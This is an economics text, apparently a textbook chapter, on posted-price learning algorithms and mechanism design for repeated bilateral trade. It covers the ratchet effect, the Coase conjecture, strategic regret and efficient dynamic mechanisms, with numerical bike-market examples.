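Real markets usually fall somewhere between perfectly stable and fully adversarial. Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Bilateral Trade With Perturbed Markets*, allow an adversary to disturb a stable market by a total amount C. If the adversary replaces the values in 1,000 meetings, for example, C is at most 1,000. Their algorithm's regret is about T^(3/4) + C log T against the best mix, and it stays at about T^(3/4) against the best fixed price, however large the disturbance. The algorithm rates each pair of prices by its gains plus a multiple of its profit, as in the calculation for the standard example. The platform does not know the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm raises the multiplier after a loss and lowers it after a profit. When the platform's balance falls below the largest loss that a single sale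 could cause, the algorithm goes back to earning money.

### How this differs from paying for efficient trade

Global budget balance relaxes only the budget requirement, which now applies to the total over all trades instead of to each trade. It needs no outside money, unlike the subsidy in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which an outsider has to keep paying. The requirements of honesty and voluntary participation stay as strict as before, because each trader still faces a final offer that they cannot influence.

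When values are independent, balancing the budget over many trades instead of in each one does not lift the theorem's limit. Babaioff and colleagues note that a Bayesian procedure that breaks even on average can be made to break even in every sale by changing only the payments. A platform that knows the distributions could therefore replace any mix of subsidized and profitable prices with a procedure that needs no transfers between meetings. Spreading the budget over many trades cannot outperform the best Bayesian procedure. It can recover some of what posted prices lose compared with that procedure, although it recovers nothing in the standard example.

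Funding the efficient VCG mechanism from a broker's profits does not help either. Myerson and Satterthwaite's profit-maximizing broker earns $4.17 per meeting, so it takes the profit from four meetings to fund one efficient meeting. Gains across all five meetings average $10 per meeting, or 60 per cent of the efficient level.

If the profits don't come, the platform in Bernasconi and colleagues' model never starts paying subsidies, so it doesn't go into debt. If the money comes from an outside investor, the investor bears the loss. A platform that copied the best mix from the first round would need credit, and its lender would bear the risk that the later profits never arrive.

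Even when the profits do come, earlier traders pay for subsidies that later traders receive. At the most profitable prices in the standard example, traders in the earning phase expect less than a third of what a single price of $50 would bring them. Anyone who knew about the two phases and could choose when to trade would wait for the second, so the guarantee depends on each person coming only once. Subsidies also attract fake sales, since one person with two accounts could repeatedly sell a bike to themselves, receiving $55 as the seller and paying $45 as the buyer, for a gain of $10 each time. Two partners who keep trading with each other could instead fund the subsidies from a shared pool, so that they pay for the subsidies they receive.

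## Searching for the value of a repeat counterpart, and why it may answer falsely

When the same two people keep trading, an intermediary needs only a price between their two reservation values, rather than one that suits a whole population, and it can keep using that price once it finds it. Suppose a workshop offers a rental shop one refurbished bike a week, and neither side's reservation value changes. If both sides answer honestly, the intermediary can keep the total loss from its search below a fixed amount, however long they trade. But each side's answers now determine the prices it will face later, which gives it a reason to answer falsely.

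### Finding a price between two fixed values

Cosson and colleagues give a simple schedule for this search. The intermediary posts the same price to both sides, trying 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on, halving the spacing each time until a sale happens. It then keeps that price permanently. If the workshop would accept $55 and the rental shop would pay $70, every failed meeting loses $15.

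| Offer | Price | Result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | workshop refuses | $15 |
| 2 | $25 | workshop refuses | $30 |
| 3 | $75 | rental shop refuses | $45 |
| 4 | $12.50 | workshop refuses | $60 |
| 5 | $37.50 | workshop refuses | $75 |
| 6 | $62.50 | both accept | $75 |

Some of these offers look wasteful because the intermediary sees only whether a sale happened. If it also saw who refused, it would know after the first offer that both values were above $50 and would reach $62.50 on the third.

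The total loss stays bounded because a search runs long only when the two values are close, which makes each failure less costly. If the first seven prices all fail, no multiple of $12.50 lies between the two values, so they are less than $12.50 apart and the seven failures cost less than $87.50 in total. Halving the difference between the values roughly doubles the number of failures but also halves the cost of each. In general, let g be the difference in hundreds of dollars, and let 1/2^m be the first spacing no larger than g. The search ends after at most 2^m − 2 failures, and g is less than 2/2^m, so the total loss is less than 2, or $200, however many meetings there are.

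Random prices work about as well. If the intermediary draws prices uniformly until one succeeds, each price has a chance g of falling between the two values, so the intermediary needs 1/g offers on average. The expected loss is (1/g − 1) · g = 1 − g. This is $85 for the workshop and the rental shop, and it is never more than $100.

In the standard example, this random search loses an average of $33.33 per pair of traders, counting the half of pairs who should never trade. Efficient trade yields an average of $16.67 per meeting, so over 100 meetings with the same pair the search captures at least 98 per cent of the efficient gains, compared with the maximum of 84.4 per cent that any unsubsidized, voluntary procedure can reach in a single sale.

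### Finding the highest price a buyer will pay

A seller's agent wants the best price, not just one that a buyer will accept. Kleinberg and Leighton studied this problem in a 2003 paper, which IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits with starting the study of learning from posted prices. Their seller has an unlimited supply of a product, such as a song, and offers it to one buyer after another. The seller's regret depends on how the buyers' values are generated.

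| Buyers' values | Growth of regret | Size at a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every buyer | log log T | about 4 |
| Drawn independently from one distribution | √T, up to a logarithmic factor | 1,000 |
| Chosen in advance by an adversary | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) report the first and third rates in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, and the second is from *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018).

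When all buyers share one value, searching for it by repeated halving leads to too many refusals. A refusal costs the seller the whole sale, while an acceptance costs only the difference between the price and the buyer's value. Suppose the seller starts with a range of $0 to $100 and the value is just above $50. The seller offers $50, which the buyer accepts, and then $75, $62.50, $56.25 and so on, all of which the buyer refuses. Narrowing the range to a millionth of its original width takes 19 refusals and costs the seller about $950.

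Kleinberg and Leighton's method raises the price in steps of 1/2 until the buyer refuses. It then returns to the last accepted price and starts a new phase with the step size squared, so the steps shrink to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256 and so on. Each phase may include many acceptances, which cost little, but only one refusal. For a value just above $50 and a million rounds, the method meets six refusals and loses about $300. Because the steps shrink so fast, the number of phases grows only with log log T, where T is the number of rounds.

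Cosson and colleagues extend this method to an intermediary that wants the largest possible margin between a fixed seller and a fixed buyer. After the first search produces a sale, the intermediary lowers the seller's payment in small steps until the seller refuses. It then returns to its starting payment, which the seller is sure to accept, and raises the buyer's price in the same way. The two refusals narrow the range for each value to a single step. Repeating this within the narrower ranges with ever smaller steps also gives regret of order log log T. The intermediary eventually pays almost exactly s and charges almost exactly b, so it keeps nearly the whole gain.

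### Values that depend on features

The workshop is more likely to sell a different bike each week. Suppose the rental shop values any bike at $20, plus $2 for each gear, minus $5 for each year of age, and the workshop uses a similar formula with other weights. The intermediary sees the gears and the age but not the weights. Cosson and colleagues describe each item by d such features and model each side's value as a fixed weighted sum of them.

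For each side, the algorithm keeps the set of weights that fit all the answers so far. For a new bike, each set gives a range of possible values. If the seller's range lies entirely below the buyer's, both sides are certain to accept a price at the top of the seller's range. If the ranges overlap, the algorithm posts a price that cuts the set of weights for the side with the wider range roughly in half. Either answer then removes a fixed fraction of that set, measured with a thin margin added around it. The gain at stake in that round is at most twice the width of the wider range, so the algorithm can lose much only while that range is still wide.

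| What the intermediary sees | Budget | Regret for gains from trade | Regret for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's answer | Balanced in every sale | d | d log log T |
| Only whether a sale happened | Total losses of about d allowed | d | d log log T |
| Only whether a sale happened | Balanced in every sale | at most d · 6^d | at most d · 6^d · log T |

These rates omit factors logarithmic in d. The rates for gains from trade do not depend on the number of rounds. An earlier method by Gaucher and colleagues had regret of about d² log T even when it received each side's answer.

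Allowing small losses helps in the second row because the intermediary can then test one side while making the other an offer it is sure to accept. If every sale must break even, the proven bound becomes very large, since d · 6^d is about 600 million with ten features.

In this model, a new buyer and seller may arrive every week, as long as all buyers share one set of weights and all sellers share another. People who trade only once have no reason to answer falsely. The result does not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because values are no longer private once the intermediary has learned the weights and can work out anyone's value from the features of the bike.

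Real buyers differ in ways that features do not capture, and Cosson and colleagues expect that this noise in values would require a weaker benchmark. Coccia and colleagues find that regret again grows as a power of T when values vary smoothly with the features but follow no particular formula.

### When the traders look ahead

Because the workshop and the rental shop deal with each other repeatedly, either can exploit the first search. At $62.50, the workshop gains $7.50 on every bike. If it refuses every price below $68.75, the schedule reaches $68.75 on the thirteenth offer. The rental shop would accept, and the workshop would then gain $13.75 on every bike. Holding out earns the workshop more if the two will meet at least 21 times. The rental shop has the same reason to refuse $62.50 and wait for $56.25, which comes up on the twelfth offer. If both hold out, they will not agree on any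 of the three prices, although each lies between their true values.

A seller whose own value is known faces a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a seller has no costs and meets the same buyer twice. The buyer's value is drawn uniformly between $0 and $100 and doesn't change. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, so they count a dollar in the second round as 90 cents. The seller asks $50 in the first round and chooses the second price after hearing the answer. The second price is a final offer, so the buyer answers it honestly.

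If the seller took answers at face value, it would set a second price of $50 after a yes and $25 after a no. A buyer who would pay $80 would accept the first offer, but buyers with values between $50 and $72.50 would refuse it, because the lower second price would be worth more to them than the first purchase. A seller who foresees this infers from a yes that the buyer's value is above $72.50 and raises the second price accordingly. Because a yes now leads to a higher second price, more buyers refuse, and the seller raises the second price again.

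This process settles at a value t, above which buyers accept the first price. After a yes, the seller's best price is t. After a no, the buyer's value is somewhere between 0 and t, and the best price is t/2. A buyer whose value is exactly t must do equally well either way:

t − 0.5 = 0.9 · (t − t/2),

so t = 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91. The buyer who would pay $80 now refuses. Accepting brings $30 today and a second price of $90.91, which this buyer would turn down. Refusing brings a second price of $45.45 and a gain of $34.55, which is worth $31.09 today.

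Every buyer who values the item between $50 and $90.91 rejects the $50 price, even though it is less than the item is worth to them. These buyers make up 45 per cent of those who refuse, so an agent that takes a refusal to mean the buyer values the item below $50 is wrong almost half the time.

The seller can avoid this by promising at the start to charge $50 in both rounds. Half of buyers then accept both times, and the seller earns 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475, or $47.50. A seller who learns from a first price of $50 instead earns

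(1 − t)(0.5 + 0.9t) + 0.9 · t²/4 ≈ 0.306.

The seller can limit this loss by setting a lower first price. If the first price is 0.55t, buyers with values above t accept it, and for any t of at least 1/2 the seller earns 1.45t − 1.225t². This is highest at t ≈ 0.59, where the first price is about $32.55. The seller earns less if t is below 1/2.

| Seller's plan | Seller's earnings | Buyer's expected gain | Share of efficient gains |
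|---|---|---|---|
| Promise $50 in both rounds | $47.50 | $23.75 | 75% |
| Ask $50 and use the answer, honest buyers | $53.13 | $26.56 | 84% |
| Ask $50 and use the answer, buyers who look ahead | $30.58 | $13.80 | 47% |
| Ask $32.55 and use the answer, buyers who look ahead | $42.91 | $30.64 | 77% |

Here efficient trade means a sale in both rounds, because the seller has no costs, and the gains add up to $95.

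An honest answer to the $50 offer would be worth $5.63 to the seller. If the buyer looks ahead, trying to use the answer costs the seller $16.92, and no first price earns more than $42.91 unless the seller promises not to use the answer. That promise can therefore be worth more to the seller than an honest answer.

Learning can hurt or help the buyer, depending on the seller's first price. At a first price of $50, it hurts both sides, because most buyers give up a worthwhile purchase in the first round. But if the seller expects these refusals and starts at $32.55, the buyer does better than under the promise, and total gains are slightly higher. A buyer's threat to refuse can therefore hold prices down, which is bad for a seller's agent but might suit an intermediary whose goal is trade.

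Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, solve the same game without discounting. The seller earns $57.14 from honest buyers and $45 from buyers who look ahead. A seller who promises a fixed price earns $50. The paper also considers a mix of the two kinds of buyer, which the seller cannot tell apart. Adding a few honest buyers to a population of buyers who look ahead reduces the seller's earnings, which reach a low of about $43.60 when 37 per cent of buyers are honest. Honest buyers pay more on average than the others, but their refusals make false refusals more believable, so the buyers who look ahead refuse more often.

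### The ratchet effect and the Coase conjecture

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. The name comes from work on planners and regulators who raise a firm's target after a good year, which gives the firm a reason to avoid good years. In the bike example, a yes corresponds to a good year. A supply chain can have a similar problem. In *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026), a manufacturer sets a wholesale price while sales gradually reveal demand, and a forward-looking retailer considers how today's order will affect what the manufacturer learns.

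More rounds make the ratchet effect worse. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, summarize results by Hart and Tirole (1988) and by Schmidt (1993) for a seller who meets one buyer n times and cannot commit to future prices. In all but the last few rounds, the seller charges the lowest value the buyer could have. If accepting a higher price would lead to high prices in many later rounds, the buyer gives up one purchase to avoid them. The seller expects this and asks only what every buyer would accept. With values between $0 and $100, the seller's total earnings stay below a fixed amount however large n is, whereas committing to a price of $50 in every round would earn $25 per round, or $2,500 over 100 rounds.

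If the relationship has no fixed end and the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, one equilibrium has the seller giving the item away in every round. Suppose the seller instead asks for a positive price. A buyer who accepts gains less than v today and nothing afterwards, because the seller will then charge as much as the buyer could possibly pay. A buyer who refuses gets the item free from the next round on, which is worth v · δ/(1 − δ). This is at least v when δ is at least 1/2, so the buyer refuses.

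It is an open question how seriously to take this bleak prediction. Patel and colleagues show that the free-item equilibrium disappears as soon as a few buyers answer honestly, because the seller can then earn something by asking. They construct other equilibria in which the seller learns and earns a fixed share of what a promise would bring, even if honest buyers are very rare. The share depends on how patient the parties are. These equilibria also exist when no buyers are honest, but then they fail some of the tests game theorists use to choose between equilibria. The two-round results are more robust, because their basic pattern survives when a minority of buyers are honest.

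The ratchet effect arises because the seller cannot promise to keep its price down after a buyer accepts an offer. When the seller has only one item to sell, the problem is instead that it cannot promise to hold its price after a refusal. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good therefore competes with its own future prices. Buyers who expect a lower price later will not pay a high one now, so if the next offer will come soon, the first price must already be close to the lowest that any buyer would pay.

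For one item, a seller with no costs and a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, Stokey and then Sobel and Takahashi worked out an equilibrium in which the first price is

√(1 − δ) / (1 + √(1 − δ)),

and the seller expects to earn half of that price. With a discount factor of 0.9 between offers, the first price is $24. At 0.99 it is $9, and at 0.9999 it is $1. A seller who could make a single final offer would ask $50 and earn $25 on average. An agent that can make offers every second instead of every week would have less bargaining power, because the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting for the next one.

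Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson confirmed Coase's conjecture in 1986 for the case where every buyer values the item at more than it costs the seller. If some buyers' values extend down to the seller's cost, as in the uniform example, other equilibria exist. Ausubel and Deneckere found that when the parties are patient, the seller's revenue can then be almost anything from zero to what a single final offer would earn, depending on what each party expects of the other.

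These low prices reduce the seller's profit but not the efficiency of the outcome. When the seller's costs are commonly known to be zero and the price is close to zero, almost every buyer buys almost immediately. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because only the buyer's value is private.

Devanur and colleagues show how the two problems are connected by letting the seller make half of the missing promise. The seller promises never to raise the price after a purchase but may still cut it after a refusal. Phone and internet companies make such promises in one-year and two-year contracts. In the two-round example with a first price of $50, this promise raises the seller's earnings from $30.58 to $42.42, which is still less than the $42.91 the seller earns with the best first price and no promise.

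The half-promise matters much more over many rounds. With it, the seller's total earnings grow roughly as √(n/2), reaching about $700 over 100 rounds, which is far more than a seller without any promise can earn but well short of $2,500. If the relationship has no fixed end, the half-promise turns repeated selling into Coase's problem, with every amount multiplied by the expected length of the relationship. Accepting a price in effect means buying the whole series of items at that price, so the buyer only has to decide how long to wait for a lower one.

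### Learning rules for a strategic buyer

A standard learning algorithm can look successful while a buyer is manipulating it. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers online advertising exchanges, where many auctions have a single bidder who returns thousands of times a day. Suppose an advertiser values each ad space at $70 but accepts only prices below $5. A bandit algorithm will settle on prices just below $5, and its regret will be low because no other fixed price would have earned more given the advertiser's responses.

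Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, here $70 per round. To show that the concern is practical, they cite a study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found advertisers bidding strategically in search auctions, at the seller's expense.

Unlike the two-round seller, the seller in their model commits to a pricing algorithm, which it announces in full before the buyer chooses a best response. Even so, strategic regret is at least one-twelfth of the buyer's horizon in the worst case. The horizon is the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to all the rounds. It is about 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. For a buyer who does not discount, it equals the number of rounds, T, so regret grows in proportion to T.

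The proof reduces the relationship to a single sale. For each value the buyer might have, we write down what would happen in every round, then pick one round at random, using the buyer's discount weights as probabilities. This gives a one-off procedure in which the buyer reports a value. As with the revelation principle, honesty is optimal because lying would only imitate a buyer with a different value, which the buyer could already have done in the repeated relationship. Any limit on a single sale therefore also applies to the average round. Baron and Besanko used a similar argument in 1984 to show that a seller never gains from being unable to commit.

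The same averaging applies when both sides' values are private. If a buyer and a seller have fixed values and equal discount factors, the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies to their relationship as a whole. In the standard example, they can capture at most 84.4 per cent of the discounted gains, however many times they meet. An honest search captures more over many meetings only because at least one side answers more truthfully than is in its interest. The argument depends on the values staying fixed, since only then can someone gain by pretending to have the same false value in every round.

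An impatient buyer is easier to learn from. Amin and colleagues propose starting at the highest possible price, lowering it slightly after each refusal, and keeping the first price the buyer accepts. A buyer who waits for a much lower price must first forgo many purchases. Strategic regret is then at most of order √T times the buyer's horizon.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina found a faster way. Repeated halving fails badly here, because a buyer who would pay $95 but refuses the first offer of $50 will never face a price above $50. Their remedy is to repeat a refused price for r rounds before lowering it. Suppose a buyer who would pay $70 faces a price of $50. By accepting, the buyer gains at least $20 now. A false refusal could at best bring a price of zero forever, starting r rounds later.

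| Buyer's discount factor | Rounds of the same price that make a false refusal unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 583 |

The repetitions also delay the seller when a refusal is honest, so it helps to combine them with a search that produces few refusals. Mohri and Muñoz Medina add them to Kleinberg and Leighton's method, reducing strategic regret to about log T · log log T for a given discount factor.

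Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, gives an algorithm that never lowers its price and has regret of order log log T, the same rate as for honest buyers. The seller does not need to know the number of rounds, T, in advance. Drutsa also shows that, for a broad class of algorithms, two price cuts in a row are enough to make regret proportional to T, because they make refusing too attractive to the buyer.

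All these results require the buyer to be less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues think this is realistic for advertising, since an ad for a new film is worth little after the release, while the website selling the space can wait for its money. The assumption is less natural for two companies that trade every week. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls the impossibility of learning when the parties are equally patient the "No Learning Theorem" and finds that it is specific to pricing. In some other repeated games, a party can learn effectively from an equally patient opponent who looks ahead.

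### Getting honest answers from a repeat counterpart

An agent can often judge how patient its counterpart is, though it cannot choose this. Someone who needs a bike this week, or whose contract is about to end, gains little from a lower price next month. Repeating a refused price makes the counterpart lose more by waiting, but only if the counterpart believes that the agent will not give in early.

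That belief is hard to create because the seller will be tempted to break the promise once the buyer refuses. Suppose the seller in the two-round example has promised to offer $50 in both rounds, and the buyer refuses the first offer because $50 really is too high. The seller then expects to earn nothing by offering $50 again but $12.50 by offering $25, and the buyer would welcome the lower price. A buyer who foresees this concession will refuse the first offer even if $50 is acceptable. Devanur and colleagues note that guarantees against lower prices are rare for this reason, while guarantees against higher prices are common and easier to enforce.

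A published algorithm or a contract with penalties would make such a promise more credible than the agent's word, provided nobody can secretly replace the algorithm after the first refusal. Full commitment may not be necessary. Devanur and colleagues consider a seller who has made the half-promise and must also set every new price at the same fraction of the highest value the buyer could still have. This rule stops the seller from dropping quickly to a low price after a refusal, and the seller earns at least 69 per cent of what full commitment would bring in.

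A buyer also has no reason to lie if the price does not depend on the buyer's own past answers. Amin and colleagues describe a seller who draws every price at random. The buyer accepts whenever the price is low enough, and the seller soon has a good estimate of what the buyer would pay. But if the seller used the estimate to set that buyer's prices, the buyer would begin to refuse prices they would otherwise accept, and the estimate would stop being useful.

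If the workshop supplies many rental shops with similar values, it can set each shop's price from the other shops' answers, so that no shop can lower its own price by refusing. Charging every shop the same price also gives each one less reason to refuse, because a single refusal then affects the price less. Immorlica and colleagues found that a seller who must charge several buyers the same price, and cannot commit to future prices, can still earn a fixed share of what it would earn with full commitment.

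## When a continuing relationship makes efficient trade possible

A repeat counterpart with a fixed value refuses good offers because the other side would use one honest answer against it in every later round. If its value changes over time, that answer soon goes out of date, so it has less to lose by being honest. Changing values also give each side a reason to keep the relationship going. A rental shop that doesn't need another bike this week may badly need one next week, so it will pay something now to be able to buy then. In a long enough relationship, such payments can replace the outside subsidy that efficient trade needs in a single sale.

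Suppose the workshop's and the rental shop's values are new random numbers between $0 and $100 every week. An intermediary runs the VCG mechanism, in which, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. The intermediary loses $16.67 a week on average, so it charges each side $8.33 a week to cover the loss. A buyer with a value of $0 would refuse to pay this fee in a single sale, but in a continuing relationship, refusing means losing all later trade. Each later week offers each side an expected gain of $16.67 for a fee of $8.33. With a discount factor of δ, those later weeks are worth 8.33 · δ/(1 − δ) dollars today, which covers this week's fee if δ is at least 1/2. Athey and Miller (2007) derived this threshold in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* for values that are independent from one round to the next.

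### How much future trade is enough

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, give an exact condition that also covers values that persist. Let Y be the average gain per round from efficient trade over the whole relationship, with later rounds discounted. If the two sides' values are independent of each other, efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade is possible exactly when

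E[Y] ≤ min E[Y | what the buyer knows at the start] + min E[Y | what the seller knows at the start].

Each minimum is the gain expected by the most pessimistic possible buyer or seller. Under a repeated VCG mechanism, each side receives the full gain from every trade, so the intermediary is short by E[Y]. It can charge joining fees to recover money, and the highest fee that drives no buyer or seller away is the minimum for that side. If the two fees together cover E[Y], the intermediary breaks even. If they don't, no other efficient procedure will do better, because, as in a single sale, the trading rule fixes each side's expected gain up to a constant. The part of E[Y] that the fees don't cover is then the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

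In the standard example, suppose each value stays the same from one round to the next with probability γ and otherwise jumps to a new random value. The most pessimistic buyer starts at 0. After t rounds, the buyer's value is still 0 with probability γᵗ, and there is nothing to gain. Otherwise the expected gain is the usual 1/6. The discounted average is

(1 − δ) Σ δᵗ(1 − γᵗ)/6 = (1/6) · δ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ).

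A seller who starts at 1 expects the same amount. Twice this amount must be at least 1/6, so 2δ(1 − γ) ≥ 1 − δγ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ).

| Chance that a value stays the same (γ) | Average time a value lasts | Smallest discount factor for efficient trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 round | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.99 |
| 1 | for ever | none below 1 |

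Efficient trade is possible only if all later rounds, after discounting, are worth at least as many present rounds as a value lasts on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rounds are worth nine present ones, so efficient trade is possible if values last nine rounds on average but not if they last ten. Just short of this threshold, a small subsidy is enough. When values last ten rounds, an outsider would have to supply about 88 cents per meeting, compared with $16.67 in a single sale.

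With a discount factor of 0.95 and values that last ten rounds, the parties can fund efficient trade themselves. Efficient trade has a present value of $333.33 over the whole relationship, which is also the amount the intermediary needs to raise. Even a buyer whose value starts at $0 expects to gain $218.39 under the VCG mechanism. If each side pays $166.67 to join, the intermediary breaks even on average, and the buyer and seller with the lowest expected gains still expect to gain about $52 each after the fee.

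Frequent changes in one side's value can compensate for infrequent changes in the other's. If the two sides' values change with probabilities ρ_B and ρ_S, the condition becomes √(ρ_B · ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and the rental shop's value changes every week, the workshop's value needs to change only about once every seven years.

Persistence makes efficient trade harder because a bad week makes more bad weeks likely. If a bad week makes a good one likely instead, efficient trade can become easier. Skrzypacz and Toikka give a two-round example in which a value of v in the first round becomes 1 − v in the second. A rental shop that stocks up this month and needs little next month might follow this pattern. The buyer who expects to gain least has a value of 1/2 in both rounds and expects a gain of 1/8 per round. Adding the seller's 1/8 gives 1/4, which is more than the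 required 1/6. If values were independent across the two rounds, efficient trade would require the parties to value the second round as much as the first.

#### Knowing more than today's value

In another of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, values change every round, but each side privately knows its own long-run average, which can be anywhere from about $33 to $67. A buyer with a $33 average and no use for the item today expects half of the usual gains, starting next round. The most pessimistic seller expects the same, so together they expect δ times E[Y]. This is too little for efficient trade however patient the two sides are, but the shortfall is small, about 17 cents per meeting when the discount factor is 0.99. With a narrower range of possible averages, patient parties can trade efficiently.

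Bell-shaped distributions lead to a similar problem. They have no lowest value, so a buyer can always start with a value so low that they gain almost nothing from the relationship. Exactly efficient trade then requires a subsidy as large as the gains from trade. But patient parties can get nearly all of those gains without a subsidy if the relationship ends whenever a trader reports an extreme starting value, which is rare. The best rule without a subsidy allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by a certain margin. This margin is widest at the start and shrinks as the starting values become less relevant. If the traders' private information is a long-run average instead, the margin grows over time, because the average matters more in later rounds.

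#### Why trading more often may not help

Trading daily instead of weekly brings the next round closer, which raises the discount factor. But it also gives values less time to change between rounds, which raises γ. Skrzypacz and Toikka find that shorter intervals always loosen the condition in the standard example, but only up to a point. If both values change at a rate λ per year and the parties discount the future at a rate r per year, efficient trade is impossible at any frequency when λ is below r. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, values that last 12 years on average are too stable for efficient trade, even between software agents that trade every second. If the parties were patient enough that r fell below λ, frequent trade would be efficient.

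### Paying each other in every round

The condition on E[Y] guarantees one of two arrangements. Either the parties commit themselves at the start and their payments balance in every round, or they may leave at any time and an outsider covers temporary deficits. Combining balanced payments with freedom to leave is harder, and it is impossible if the relationship has a known last round, because that round is a single sale to which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

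*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) describes a simple procedure for this harder case. In every round, the buyer and seller each pay the intermediary a fee based only on the previous round's reports, and the intermediary then runs the VCG mechanism. For example, suppose values last ten rounds on average. If the buyer last reported $90 and the seller $20, the intermediary expects to lose about $63 on the next round and must collect that much in fees to break even. If the buyer had reported $20 and the seller $90, it would need only 39 cents.

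A buyer whose value has just dropped from $90 to nothing therefore owes a large fee, so the relationship has to be worth more to keep that buyer. Skrzypacz and Toikka state this stricter condition for relationships without a fixed end, in which each side sees the other's past reports. In the standard example, the condition raises the smallest discount factor that allows efficient trade from 0.67 to 0.84 for values that last two rounds, and from 0.91 to 0.97 for values that last ten. The minimum stays at 0.5 for independent values.

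An intermediary may also want the freedom to leave. Lamba allows for this by requiring that, at every point in the relationship, the intermediary expects at least to break even from then on. Lamba proves that, under this condition, the two sides could produce the same trades without an intermediary, using payments to each other that balance in every round.

Payments of this kind are easiest to see with independent values. Let the buyer pay the seller

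25 + 50(b² − s²) dollars

every week, with b and s in hundreds of dollars, whether or not the bike changes hands. If the buyer reports $70 and the seller $40, the bike is sold and the buyer pays $41.50. If the reports are reversed, there is no sale and the buyer pays $8.50 for nothing. A $70 buyer who reported $71 would pay about 70.5 cents more and would get the bike in one more week out of a hundred, which is worth 70 cents. Reporting $69 would save 69.5 cents and lose 70 cents' worth of bike. Honesty is therefore best on average, and the same is true for the seller.

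This is a version of the procedure that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found for single sales, where it fails because some participants expect a loss. A buyer with a value of $0 expects to lose $8.33 this week but, in a continuing relationship, to gain an average of $8.33 in each later week, so a discount factor of 1/2 is again enough.

When values persist, this week's reports change what each side expects next week. Next week's payments then have to change too, which creates new ways to profit from lying. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, found payments that keep the budget balanced and honesty optimal in a wide class of such problems, including those with more than two parties. Each party is paid the change that its new report makes to the others' expected present and future gains. The others fund this payment but cannot raise or lower it on average by lying, because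 honest news is on average neither better nor worse than they expected. Athey and Segal also showed that sufficiently patient parties will stay in the relationship voluntarily if there are finitely many possible values and no starting value has a permanent influence.

### When one side can find out the other's value

The balanced payments may no longer make honesty the best choice if one party learns the other's report before making its own. A buyer who values the bike at $70 and discovers that the seller has reported $40 can report $41, still get the bike and pay about $25 instead of $41.50. Athey and Miller therefore require that honesty be best for each party even when it knows the other's current value. They argue that it is hard to stop a trader from delaying a report or spying on the other side, and that people who know each other well enough to agree on the odds are unlikely to be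 trading anonymously.

With this stricter kind of honesty, efficient trade is impossible if payments must balance in every round, however patient the parties are. Each side's reward must equal the whole gain from trade, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the other side's value. For the payments to cancel out, the gain would have to be the sum of one part that depends only on the buyer's value and another that depends only on the seller's. For example, the buyer's value might be $50 or $90 and the seller's $20 or $60. The $90 buyer and $20 seller can gain $70 by trading, the $50 buyer and $60 seller can gain nothing, and each of the other two pairings can gain $30. If the gain were such a sum, the first two pairings would have the same total gain as the other two, but their totals are $70 and $60.

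Promises about later rounds don't close this gap. If all later trade is efficient, one side's future can improve only at the other's expense, so promised gains and losses must cancel out, just as payments between the two sides do. The parties could threaten to give up some later trade, but this wastes gains from trade. Athey and Miller calculated the best arrangement numerically for a variety of distributions and often found it was the same posted price in every round. Where another arrangement was better, the improvement was very small. With uniform values, the best arrangement is a price of $50 in every round, whatever the discount factor.

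#### A shared account

Efficient trade requires some way to absorb the imbalances. Under the VCG mechanism with a weekly fee of $8.33 from each trader, the intermediary gains $16.67 in a week without a sale and loses up to $83.33 in a week with a very valuable one. It breaks even on average, but its accumulated losses will eventually exceed any fixed limit, so only an insurer with unlimited funds could offer this arrangement indefinitely.

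Athey and Miller show that a limited account works nearly as well. The buyer and seller pay into and draw on a shared bank account, with their own property as collateral, and the rules of trade depend on the balance. With uniform values and a discount factor of 0.95, the account works as follows.

| Balance | Which trades take place | Usual change in the balance | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
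| $0 to $77 | only some worthwhile ones, so that no money leaves the account | up | 2.2% |
| $77 to $443 | all worthwhile ones | up | 48.7% |
| $443 to $741 | all worthwhile ones | down | 48.8% |
| $741 to $752 | none, and the traders withdraw money | down | 0.3% |

The two middle ranges have the same trades but different fees. In the lower one, the traders together keep about $11 of the average gain of $16.67 and save the rest. In the upper one, they receive about $22.40, partly from their savings. Falling from the upper range to the lower one therefore reduces their future income, and a trader might lie to avoid it. To remove this incentive, the traders withdraw an extra $216 when they move down to the lower range and deposit the same amount when they move up to the upper one. The account has to be large enough for these transfers, which grow as the traders become more patient.

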